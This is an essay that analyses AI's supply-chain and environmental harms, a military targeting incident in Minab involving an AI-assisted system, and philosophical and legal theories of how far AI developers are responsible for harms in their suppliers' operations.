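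The industry's worst known pollution is older. Santa Clara County in California, the centre of Silicon Valley, has 23 Superfund sites (places the US government lists for toxic clean-up), more than any other county. Electronics companies contaminated most of them, often by letting solvents leak from underground tanks, and crews are still treating the groundwater more than 40 years later. In South Korea, Samsung apologised in 2018 to people who fell ill after working in its chip and display factories and agreed to compensate them. A government study the next year found that women in the country's chip factories had died of leukaemia 2.3 times as often as women workers in general.

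AI's share of these past injuries is close to zero. They are evidence of the harm the industry's chemicals can do when employers handle them badly, and of how long that harm takes to be discovered. Factories are cleaner now, but they use newer chemicals, including PFAS, which break down extremely slowly in the environment. If today's AI chip production is harming workers or groundwater, the proof may not appear until the 2040s.

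### Discarded servers

The world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, according to the UN's *Global E-waste Monitor* (2024), and formally recycled only about 22% of it. The monitor projects 82 million tonnes in 2030.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Computational Science*, Peng Wang, Asaf Tzachor and others projected that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of discarded servers from 2020 to 2030. In their highest scenario, the amount reaches 2.5 million tonnes in 2030 alone, or about 3% of the world's electronic waste that year. The figure for 2023 was about 2,600 tonnes, so the scenario assumes a nearly thousandfold rise in seven years. It also depends on how soon operators replace their servers. The team calculated that longer use, repair and recycling could reduce the total by 16% to 86%.

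Weight is a poor measure of the harm from discarded hardware, because a tonne of circuit boards does far more harm when burned on an open fire than when processed in a sealed smelter. In Guiyu, a town in southern China that was once among the world's largest centres for taking apart old electronics, workers melted circuit boards over coal stoves. Researchers reported in 2007 that young children there had an average of 15.3 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, compared with 9.9 in a neighbouring town that didn't do this work. Lead at either level can harm a child's developing brain.

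Those boards came mostly from computers, printers and televisions. Large data-centre operators usually sell old servers or send them to certified recyclers, but nobody tracks the servers after a resale or two. The number of AI servers that end up on open fires is therefore unknown. Coldicutt and colleagues conclude that the burdens of the whole chain, from ruined habitats to electronic waste, fall disproportionately on poorer countries and marginalised communities, and that researchers haven't measured them well enough. There is much better evidence about who suffers than about how much of the harm is due to AI.

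| Stage | Size of the whole | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 11% of today's demand, for all data centres in 2030 | Unknown |
| Rare earths | More than 3% of today's demand, for all data centres in 2030 | Unknown |
| Copper and silicon | About 2% of today's demand, for all data centres in 2030 | Unknown |
| Cobalt | About three-quarters mined in Congo | Unknown, probably very small |
| Tantalum | About 40% mined in Congo | Unknown |
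| Water for chips | About 100 million cubic metres at TSMC in 2023 | Perhaps 4% to 15% |
| Electronic waste | 82 million tonnes expected in 2030 | Up to about 3% |

### Is "violence" the right word?

People who call such harm violence usually argue that it is serious, foreseeable and avoidable, and that its victims never agreed to it. If a man put lead in a village well, people would call it violence. In Guiyu, thousands of small workshops released lead over many years. The injuries were serious, doctors had known for generations what lead does to children, safer ways to recycle existed, and no child had consented. It is hard to see why this should be a milder wrong because it happened slowly or because many people caused it.

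The argument is weaker further up the supply chain. Adults who dig cobalt by hand agreed to the job in some sense, under much the same pressures as data workers in Nairobi. Even if a harm is violent, calling AI itself violent requires AI to cause a substantial part of that harm, and the evidence so far doesn't establish this for mining or discarded hardware. Any buyer can say that its own share is tiny, and in a structure like the one Galtung describes, every buyer may be right. That is a good reason to demand figures from developers, but not to assume that the figures are large.

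Calling pollution violent also seems to accuse someone of intending the harm. Galtung treats guilt as a separate question, which people have traditionally settled by looking at intention. He avoids the word "exploitation" partly because it can lead to unfounded accusations of intent. Separating violence from guilt works in a journal article, where readers have the definition in front of them, but most people who see "violence" in a headline about AI will assume an attacker. A critic who needs the broad definition to call a harm violent shouldn't rely on the word's ordinary meaning to condemn the company.

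Galtung defines violence very broadly. He counts unequal access to transport as a form of physical violence when it keeps many people from leaving the place where they live. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady criticised this kind of definition in *Morality and Political Violence* (2008), partly because he worried that it groups together problems that need different remedies. A ceasefire can stop the shooting in Rubaya, for example, but cleaning the groundwater in California requires other measures.

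*Structural Violence*, a reply to Coady, argues that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of Coady's criticisms. Galtung distinguishes the two kinds of violence and wants action against both, so he isn't confused about remedies. The charge that he weakens the word "violence" is harder to answer. His definition would even give developers a defence. If a new model could help cure a disease, delaying it would keep patients below their potential, so the delay would also be violence by Galtung's test.

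The word "violence" may also add nothing. Galtung himself sometimes writes "social injustice" to avoid overworking it. Economists would call the lead in Guiyu an externality, because it harmed people who had no part in the trade. Defenders of "violence" can fairly reply that "externality" suggests a fee could settle the harm, and nobody should be able to buy the right to poison a child. But saying that the trade violated the children's rights would make that point equally well.

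In Nixon's phrase "slow violence", the word "slow" is more useful than "violence". Because such harms happen slowly, incident databases miss them and a legal threshold based on a single incident can't capture them. But readers of a system card would learn more from the tonnage of discarded servers and the names of the smelters than from any of these terms.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The strike was violent in the ordinary sense of the word. In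 Galtung's terms it was direct violence, because particular people chose the target and fired, even though they apparently mistook the school for part of a naval base.

AI is linked to violence here through a customer's use of it. The US military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that uses Anthropic's Claude.

Outdated data was fairly clearly the main cause of the mistake. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military investigation had preliminarily found the US responsible, and that officers had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the base next door, but a wall had separated them since about 2016. Air Force Times notes that the school even had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports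 that a US analyst flagged the change in 2019, but that the people choosing targets never saw the note because their systems weren't connected. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

Sources disagree about AI's part in the mistake. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI among a series of preventable failures, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). These accounts conflict less than they seem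 to, because relying too much on a tool is a human error. The later account probably deserves more weight because the investigators had more time, but outsiders can't check it until the Pentagon publishes the review.

Claude's role is even less certain. The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part. Klare's (2026) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. But Maven contains much other software besides Claude, so this doesn't establish that Claude picked the school.

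Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, also reports that Amodei thinks the use didn't break the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The value of that decision depends on how much time the person has to make it. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although many teams could have worked at once. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence.

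The human decision also matters under California's SB 53. The strike killed about three times as many people as the law's threshold of 50 for a single incident, but it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. The model would have had to meet a further condition, such as acting without meaningful human supervision, and the law also exempts lawful activity by the federal government.

Anthropic could have tested Claude on mock target files before release. Evaluators could have prepared 1,000 files in which 20 buildings carried an outdated military label, although newer photographs or a website identified them as schools or clinics. They could then have counted how many of the 20 the model flagged, and how many strikes officers approved after reading its summaries under time pressure. If the model had missed half of those buildings, that would have been a good reason to keep it out of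 targeting.

A good test result would not necessarily have saved the school. Claude could not have flagged the 2019 note without receiving it, and no test at Anthropic would have revealed that the note was in a separate system. Staff might also have ignored a warning from Claude. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets already had alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", The New Arab reports.

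Checks after each strike would reveal more. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Maven's record supports his concern. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that in 2019 Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers and left a third without his right arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. Only the military has the records that could show whether it has, and if Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what Claude did in Minab, the company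 can't do these checks by itself.

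## What makes a developer responsible

Most harms outside a model's answers occur in other companies' operations. A utility burns coal, an outsourcing firm sets wages and a mining company digs ore, so a developer can often truthfully say that another company did the damage. Whether that is a good defence depends on what "responsible" means, and people use the word in at least four senses when they argue about AI.

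### Cause, law, blame and duty

A company is causally responsible for a harm if the harm happened partly because of what the company did. It is legally responsible if a court or regulator can make it pay, stop or clean up. It is morally responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, if it acted wrongly and has no good excuse.

Causing a harm, being legally liable for it and deserving blame for it do not always go together. A company whose storage tank leaks after an earthquake may have to pay for the damage under strict liability, although nobody would blame it. A developer that contracts for power from an old coal plant is one cause of the smoke. If the plant has its permits, the developer is very unlikely to be legally liable, and people disagree about whether it deserves blame.

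A company is usually to blame only if it knew, or should have known, what it was doing. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility for consequences requires foreseeing them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains. That dispute matters less here because newspapers and researchers have reported on power-station smoke and labellers' wages for years, so a developer that never asks a contractor what it pays has chosen not to know.

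The fourth sense is a duty to act now, which someone can have without being to blame for anything. A lifeguard, for example, is responsible for rescuing a swimmer even though she didn't push him in.

### The argument from contribution

The simplest argument for holding developers responsible has three premises:

1. A developer's demand for computing and data work foreseeably adds to a harm.
2. The developer could reduce that harm at a reasonable cost, for example by choosing another site or power source, training a smaller model or changing its contractors' terms.
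3. Anyone who foreseeably adds to a serious harm and could reduce it at a reasonable cost should do so, and should help to repair the harm that remains.

Developers' demand causes some of these harms, but it is doubtful that it causes all of them. Operators build AI data centres because developers want the capacity, and workers sort violent text for a chatbot's filter because a developer ordered the filter. But AI's demand for cobalt may be too small to have caused any mine to open.

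Whether a cost is reasonable depends partly on how much harm the money would prevent. Han and colleagues estimate that a training run using as much electricity as Llama 3.1's would do about $2.3 million less damage to health in Prineville, Oregon, than in Altoona, Iowa. If moving the run to Oregon costs $500,000, leaving it in Iowa is hard to defend. At $20 million, the developer could probably protect more people by spending the money on pollution controls instead.

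A developer's duty to repair harm is more contentious than its duty to reduce it. If a developer has taken every reasonable step and its data centre still makes a few people ill, it might argue that it owes them nothing because it did nothing wrong. Making the developer pay still seems fairer than leaving the cost with neighbours who had no choice in the matter, since the developer chose the activity, keeps the profit and, unlike them, can add the cost to its prices.

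The argument has a gap. If the harm would have been exactly the same without the developer, the developer added nothing to it, and the argument doesn't establish that the developer has any duty.

### Complicity

The philosopher Christopher Kutz tried to close gaps of this kind in *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman made much difference to the firestorm. Kutz thinks it is absurd to conclude that none of the airmen has anything to answer for, though this might follow if people were responsible only for the difference they make. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about the book, suggests that something would be morally wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what had happened because he hadn't affected the number of deaths.

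Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally participate in it with others, "independently of the actual difference I make". Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses two of his cases. In the first, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research in a university lab funded by the US Defense Department. She says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

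Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people can comfortably believe a narrow description of their own job. She would ask instead whether the description is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation. That seems a better test for companies, which don't have a psychology in the ordinary sense. A developer that takes all the capacity of a data centre can't coherently say it has nothing to do with the running of the site, because the site runs for nobody else.

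Kutz's principle applies less clearly to pollution. A developer and its landlord both intend to keep the chips running, but neither wants the exhaust. Lawson (2013) would expand the principle so that people are blameworthy for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it. This covers the developer, but it may also cover the electrician and everyone who pays for the chatbot. Some customers do reason this way. Climate Insiders reports that Daniel Gershenson and Enduring Planet publicly gave up Anthropic's products because of a data centre that Anthropic had rented.

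A principle that reaches so many people needs a way to tell serious complicity from trivial complicity. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer one in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They separate co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong itself, from contributors, whose acts help somebody else to commit it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for a contributor's blame:

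Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew that the act was wrong. Badness is the seriousness of the main wrong. Contribution covers how essential the help was, how close the help was to the harm and whether the contributor could have reversed the help. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility and therefore gets zero blame.

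Developers don't share the purpose of making anyone ill, so only the first half of the formula applies to them. A subscriber who knows as much as the developer, but contributes a millionth as much, then gets a millionth of the blame. This fits common sense, but it brings back the question of difference that Kutz wanted to leave out. The formula also works better as a checklist than as a calculation, because its second half omits badness. Sharing the purpose of a petty theft would therefore seem to add as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre.

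### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Iris Marion Young (2005), a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, starts from clothing factories, describing how the US retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines. It ordered from an American importer, which passed its specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which used several factories, some of which gave work to people in their homes. Retailers could say they employed none of these workers. The factory owners could say they had to keep wages down because they were close to bankruptcy and the companies above them set the prices.

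Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under this model, responsibility falls on a particular wrongdoer whose voluntary act caused the harm. She wants to keep it for managers who beat workers or break labour law. But she thinks it doesn't account for structural injustice, in which many people following normal rules together put a large group under threat of domination or deprivation. Her alternative is the social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process shares a responsibility to change it.

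This responsibility differs from liability. Punishing a factory manager doesn't clear the brand that placed the order. Young also questions conditions that a court would treat as normal, such as high unemployment or rushed seasonal orders. The responsibility is mainly to prevent future harm, and people can meet it only by acting together, because one shopper or retailer can't change an industry. Young also thinks this approach works better in public debate, because accused companies look for someone else to blame, whereas she asks them to act "without blaming anyone in particular".

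The 2005 essay mentions power as one reason why some people have more responsibility than others, and leaves the details for later. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, Young gives four considerations. Here they are with examples from AI:

- Power: how much an organisation can influence the process. A developer that spends billions on computing has far more power than its users.
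- Privilege: how much it gains from the process, and so how easily it could accept a change.
- Interest: how much it stands to gain from reform. Data workers and people who live near turbines have the strongest interest, so they share the responsibility too.
- Collective ability: whether it can use an existing organisation to act with others. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and could use a similar body to agree on minimum conditions for data work.

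Young argues that victims share the responsibility because workers know the most about their conditions and reforms designed without them often fail. But a moderator with a one-week contract can do very little without outside help, as Young accepts.

Participation may also be the wrong test. A company that could easily stop an injustice it has no part in seems to have some duty to do so, just as a passer-by should rescue a drowning child. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a different problem in her foreword to the 2011 book. If responsibility always concerns the future, a company can neglect it year after year without ever becoming guilty. It seems that a developer can have a duty without being at fault, then come to deserve blame by ignoring that duty.

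Young's model suits minerals and carbon dioxide best, because nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular developer. It suits xAI's turbines less well, because researchers have measured the plume and the owner is known. In that case, talk of shared responsibility could lead people to blame the owner too little.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Researchers have found the same problem in AI. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine categories of accountability failure in AI, one of which is the division of work between companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" situation in which each company can plausibly blame another. *Expert Assessment*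 (2025) applies this to environmental harm, where each company can claim that the most serious damage is outside its responsibility.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people working on AI across eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought that dealing with it was the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

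One engineer compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipes. If a customer uses it to make gun barrels, he said, he doesn't know how he could stop it. Another built translation demos from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the parts because other people had made them, and he left the problem of bias to the client that would eventually run the service. A technical lead whose company sold virtual reality to defence customers was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users. To Widder and Nafus, the engineers seemed to be stating what they believed were facts rather than making excuses.

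The study's main explanation is modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. No one could build large systems without it, but it may lead engineers to treat harm as another team's responsibility. One interviewee said that nobody had given him time for responsible AI, so it wasn't part of his work. Teams commonly passed the ethics paperwork to contractors, and in one case this included the first model card.

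Some engineers acted when they could see who would suffer. One watched a client's videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project object tracking, but the software would have recorded the workers' breaks as idle time. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest. Another team removed tools that would have made it easy to adapt face-detection software to identify people.

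The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out and mostly concern bias and misuse. Engineers are probably even less likely to see power stations or labellers' pay as part of their job, though Widder and Nafus didn't test this. They do suggest that customers should routinely ask AI suppliers whether the people who labelled the data earned an appropriate wage, as buyers of physical goods often do.

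When many people are involved, it can be hard to find out who did what, but that doesn't mean nobody is responsible. This difficulty excuses an engineer more than the company, whose managers can see several parts of the chain at once and sign the contracts that connect them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. A large developer would often rank near the top on these measures.

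Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, goes further and claims that companies designed the fragmentation so that those who profit would never have to account for the harm. That intent is difficult to prove because companies also outsource to save money and time. But if a company knows the arrangement has this effect and keeps it anyway, it can no longer call the effect accidental.

### Small shares and other people's choices

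A developer could argue that its own contribution to these harms is too small to matter. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) adds up Anthropic's computing contracts and estimates that the company could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. That would be less than 0.1% of the world's emissions.

Derek Parfit answered this kind of reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that sends a tiny extra current to each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes nobody noticeably worse off.

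Parfit's torturers are a loose comparison, because they produce nothing of value and developers do. But a small share of global emissions can still cause a lot of harm. R. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) estimates that about 4,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide cause one extra death by the end of this century if the world does little about emissions. On that estimate, 32 million tonnes would cause roughly 7,200 deaths. The uncertainty is enormous, and the paper's lowest estimate is zero extra deaths. Still, the size of everyone else's emissions doesn't affect how many people a developer's own emissions hurt.

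Developers can also point out that somebody else made the decisive choice, such as a utility that decided to burn gas or a contractor that decided what to pay. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré showed how often lawyers treat a later person's free and deliberate act as the cause of a harm, and not the earlier contributions to it. This makes sense when the later choice is unexpected. If a developer hires a reputable firm at a fair price and the firm secretly cheats its staff, most of the blame belongs to the firm.

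Someone else's free choice excuses a developer much less when the developer could predict that choice and paid for it. A developer that needs 300 megawatts within months, in a region where the grid can't supply them, has more or less ordered gas turbines. If other people's free choices always removed responsibility, no one could be an accomplice, because an accomplice always acts through someone else's free choice.

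### Obeying the law

A more serious defence is that the developer and its suppliers obey the law. When officials grant a permit, they decide how much pollution a community should accept in return for jobs, taxes and electricity. A company could reasonably say that it should not replace an elected government's decision with its own moral opinions.

Obeying the law doesn't remove a developer's duty to make cheap improvements, though it is a good defence against punishment and a fair one against harsh blame. A company is free to pollute less than its permit allows and to pay more than the minimum wage. An elected government also decides mainly for its own voters. The Southaven turbines needed Mississippi's approval, although most of the people their exhaust is likely to kill live in other states.

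How a company stays within the law also matters. The Standard's *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* reports that xAI claimed its Memphis turbines needed no federal permit because they were only for temporary use. A company that relies on an exemption for temporary machines can't say that officials weighed the harm and accepted it, because the exemption meant they never had to.

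### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They aren't binding law, but they are the most widely used way to divide responsibility between a company and its suppliers. They distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm. The examples below come from a 2012 guide from the UN's human rights office.

| The company... | Example | What it should do |
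|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A factory is the main polluter of a community's drinking water | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| Contributes to it | A retailer changes an order at the last minute without changing the deadline or price, so its supplier breaks labour standards | Stop its contribution, use its influence over what remains and help with a remedy |
| Is directly linked to it | A supplier breaks its contract by passing embroidery to children who work at home | Use its influence to prevent the harm |

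According to the Council of Europe's *Relevant non-binding instruments*, a company that is only directly linked to a harm doesn't have to provide a remedy, though it may help provide one. Under the Principles, a company that lacks influence should try to gain more, such as by acting with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after considering whom that would hurt. For example, more than a thousand people were due to lose their jobs when Meta left Sama.

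Companies that contribute to a harm are expected to help remedy it, while those only directly linked to it are not, so companies have an interest in being classed as directly linked. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose standards also distinguish between causing, contributing to and being directly linked to harm, says that a contribution must be substantial to count, which leaves considerable room for argument.

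In 2026 the OECD published guidance on due diligence for companies that develop and use AI. *Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses*, an article on the OECD's website, gives examples of risks that include low pay and psychological distress among data workers, and the energy and water that data centres use. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* nonetheless calls the final text disappointing because it fails to identify many of AI's human and environmental risks. A company could follow the guidance conscientiously and still overlook a harm that the guidance doesn't list.

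### A developer that owns the turbines

xAI runs both its data centres and the turbines beside them, so it causes the pollution in the Guiding Principles' sense. Contribution and complicity lead to the same result, and in Lepora and Goodin's terms xAI is a principal. The regulator's assurance that it needed no permit makes it less blameworthy but doesn't remove its duty to clean up the exhaust.

Repair is complicated because the deaths in Qiang and colleagues' estimate are statistical, so xAI couldn't identify the victims' families to compensate them. It could pay for catalysts, air monitors and clinics in the places under the plume. For people hundreds of miles away, reducing the pollution is probably the only practical remedy.

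Anthropic may soon be in a similar position. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, describes how Anthropic took over another company's orders for gas generators. Unlike a tenant, who can say that the landlord chose the equipment, a developer that buys its own generators can decide where they go and which pollution controls they have, unless it resells them.

### A developer that rents

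On 6 May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, from xAI's parent company, SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) gives the capacity as more than 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month.

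Anthropic can't have caused the pollution of 2024 and 2025, because it wasn't using the Memphis data center then. But it almost certainly knew about it. E&E News' report on the deal, *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*, mentions the unpermitted turbines. Musk had also delayed a promised water recycling plant, so the site still used the city's drinking water for cooling.

Anthropic takes all the site's capacity, so the power and water used there now serve Anthropic's models. Anthropic therefore seems to be "contributing" to any harm that this use does. The turbines in the NAACP's lawsuit power Colossus 2 instead. Anthropic's rent helps finance the company that runs them, which is probably a "direct link" at most.

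A clause requiring SpaceX to finish the water plant and control the exhaust would probably have been cheap compared with the rent of $15 billion a year. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the much larger Southaven turbines cause $49 million in damage a year, about 0.3% of the rent. The companies didn't disclose the terms, so such a clause may exist. Anthropic has promised to cover increases in electricity prices, but *Covering electricity price increases* refers to "our data centers", which fits a site built for the company better than one it rents from a rival.

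Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic had been restricting subscribers' use at busy times. That was a good commercial reason to sign, but longer waits for chatbot users did not force Anthropic to do so. Willison quotes even Andy Masley, who often defends data centres against their critics, as saying of Colossus, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center".

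Anthropic could answer that another company would have taken the site, which is quite plausible. Constantin reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, which gave it a reason to look for a tenant. Google was also renting capacity from SpaceX. If Anthropic had refused, the site would probably have gone on using the same power and water for someone else.

Under Lepora and Goodin's idea of a potentially essential contribution, a backup assassin whose colleague might have missed still contributes to the murder plot, though less than if the plot had depended on him. Likewise, the likelihood of another tenant makes Anthropic's contribution less essential but doesn't eliminate it. That likelihood also doesn't show that the other tenant would have accepted the same terms.

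The excuse becomes weaker still when two companies use it. Google could say that Anthropic would have rented the computers, and Anthropic could say the same about Google. According to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two companies together now provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue. While computing is scarce, SpaceX might turn away one demanding tenant, but losing both would be much harder. It would therefore be difficult for SpaceX to refuse a joint request for catalysts on every turbine, although the two companies would need to check that competition law allows them to make one. This is what Young means by collective ability.

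### A developer whose contractor underpays

OpenAI's use of Sama in Kenya is the best-known example. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, writes that OpenAI disavowed responsibility for the labellers' pay and conditions because it had outsourced the work, as Nike had once disavowed responsibility for its shoe factories. Nike gave up that position, and in 2005 published the names and addresses of the factories that made its products.

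Under the Guiding Principles, OpenAI's responsibility for low pay differs from its responsibility for trauma. The $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama probably left room for better wages, so OpenAI appears directly linked to the low wages. It would have contributed to them if it had offered $3 an hour and demanded the results within days, much like the retailer in the UN's guide.

OpenAI's responsibility for trauma differs from its responsibility for low pay because the client decides what the workers read. OpenAI needed the disturbing text for its filter, so it contributed to any psychological injury that reading it caused, regardless of what Sama paid. It should therefore help with a remedy, for example by paying for counselling that continues after the contract ends. It should also use its influence over pay by writing a minimum wage into the contract and checking what workers receive.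 Ending the contract would be the easiest way for OpenAI to end its link to the harm, but it would probably be the worst option for the workers.

### Is this the government's job?

McKeown argues in *Individuals as Agents of Justice* that individuals, as well as the state, are agents of justice, though many people think duties of this kind belong mainly to governments. McKeown notes that people have tended to see the state as the main agent since John Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions.

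The practical case for leaving these harms to governments is strong. A developer that voluntarily pays for cleaner power or better wages may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a law binds them all. Elected officials also have a better claim than a company's managers to decide how much pollution is worth accepting for faster computers. Young largely agrees. She writes that the state is the proper agent to guarantee a minimum standard for wages and working conditions, so that decent employers needn't fear cheaper rivals.

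It would be sensible to divide responsibility among governments, operators and developers according to what each can control. Governments should limit pollution, protect workers and ensure people can object before officials approve a site. Operators should meet the limits, maintain the equipment and measure the pollution it produces. Developers should decide how much computing they need, choose among operators, put conditions in their contracts and report the totals across all the sites a model uses, since nobody else can add them up.

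The division of responsibility works only if governments carry out their duties. In a 2025 report, the United Nations described the uptake of AI by states and businesses as "mainly unregulated" and said that existing ways to seek a remedy were having trouble keeping up. But under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond obeying national law and applies even where a government can't or won't enforce those rights.

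Governments sometimes weaken rules deliberately. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that would have required large companies to carry out due diligence. Early in 2026, after business groups objected, it limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, postponed it until 2029 and dropped a common rule on civil liability. A developer may reasonably do less paperwork after such a decision. But the change did not make any labeller's job safer, so the moral reasons for checking on contractors are as strong as before.

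Lobbying undermines the argument for leaving these duties to governments. A company can't consistently say that the government should deal with pollution while paying lobbyists to stop it from doing so. The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks companies should generally concentrate on profit, but in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) he argues that markets justify the pursuit of profit only when they work properly, so companies shouldn't exploit market failures such as pollution or oppose rules meant to correct them.

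In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic asked the US government to speed up permits and environmental reviews for data centres and power lines. A faster review can protect people as well as a slower one if the agency has enough staff and the emission limits stay the same, but it protects them less if the time is saved by cutting public hearings or air modelling. A developer that says governments should deal with environmental and social harms could publish what it and its trade associations ask governments to do about them, so that residents near its data centres could see how it wants reviews to be sped up.

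## Whether benefits can offset the harm

A developer can accept responsibility for some harm and still argue that AI's benefits will outweigh the damage from running it. In Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), an investor makes roughly this argument in urging people in climate technology to stop worrying about AI. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, rejected the argument in November 2026, saying that promised savings "cannot excuse rising pollution now" (Borenstein and McDermott, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, 2026).

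The argument needs four premises:

1. The benefits of AI are large.
2. They depend on the activity that does the harm.
3. They outweigh the harm.
4. If benefits outweigh a harm, they justify it.

### Two hundred million proteins

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best example for the defence. A protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs will bind to it, and finding a single shape in the laboratory can take years. By 2021 biologists had found fewer than 200,000. AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million, as Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) note in *Green and intelligent*, and the work won a Nobel Prize. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* puts the acceleration at 45,000-fold. DeepMind put the predictions online for free, so a small laboratory studying a neglected disease can look up a structure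 in minutes. Some predictions are poor, and a structure is only an early step towards a medicine, but the first premise seems true of at least some AI.

AlphaFold provides much less support for the second premise. DeepMind trained it on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. Even if each core had drawn a kilowatt, the run would have used about 34,000 kilowatt-hours, less than a thousandth of what 20,000 modern chips use in 60 days. Earlier experiments and the predictions used additional energy, but AlphaFold did not require a gigawatt data centre.

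Joshi (2026) found something similar in *The AI Climate Hoax*, which examines prominent claims that AI will help the climate. Most of the claims were about what he calls traditional AI, meaning narrow tools such as image classifiers. Only 26% of these cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. He found no case of a consumer chatbot leading to substantial, verifiable cuts in emissions.

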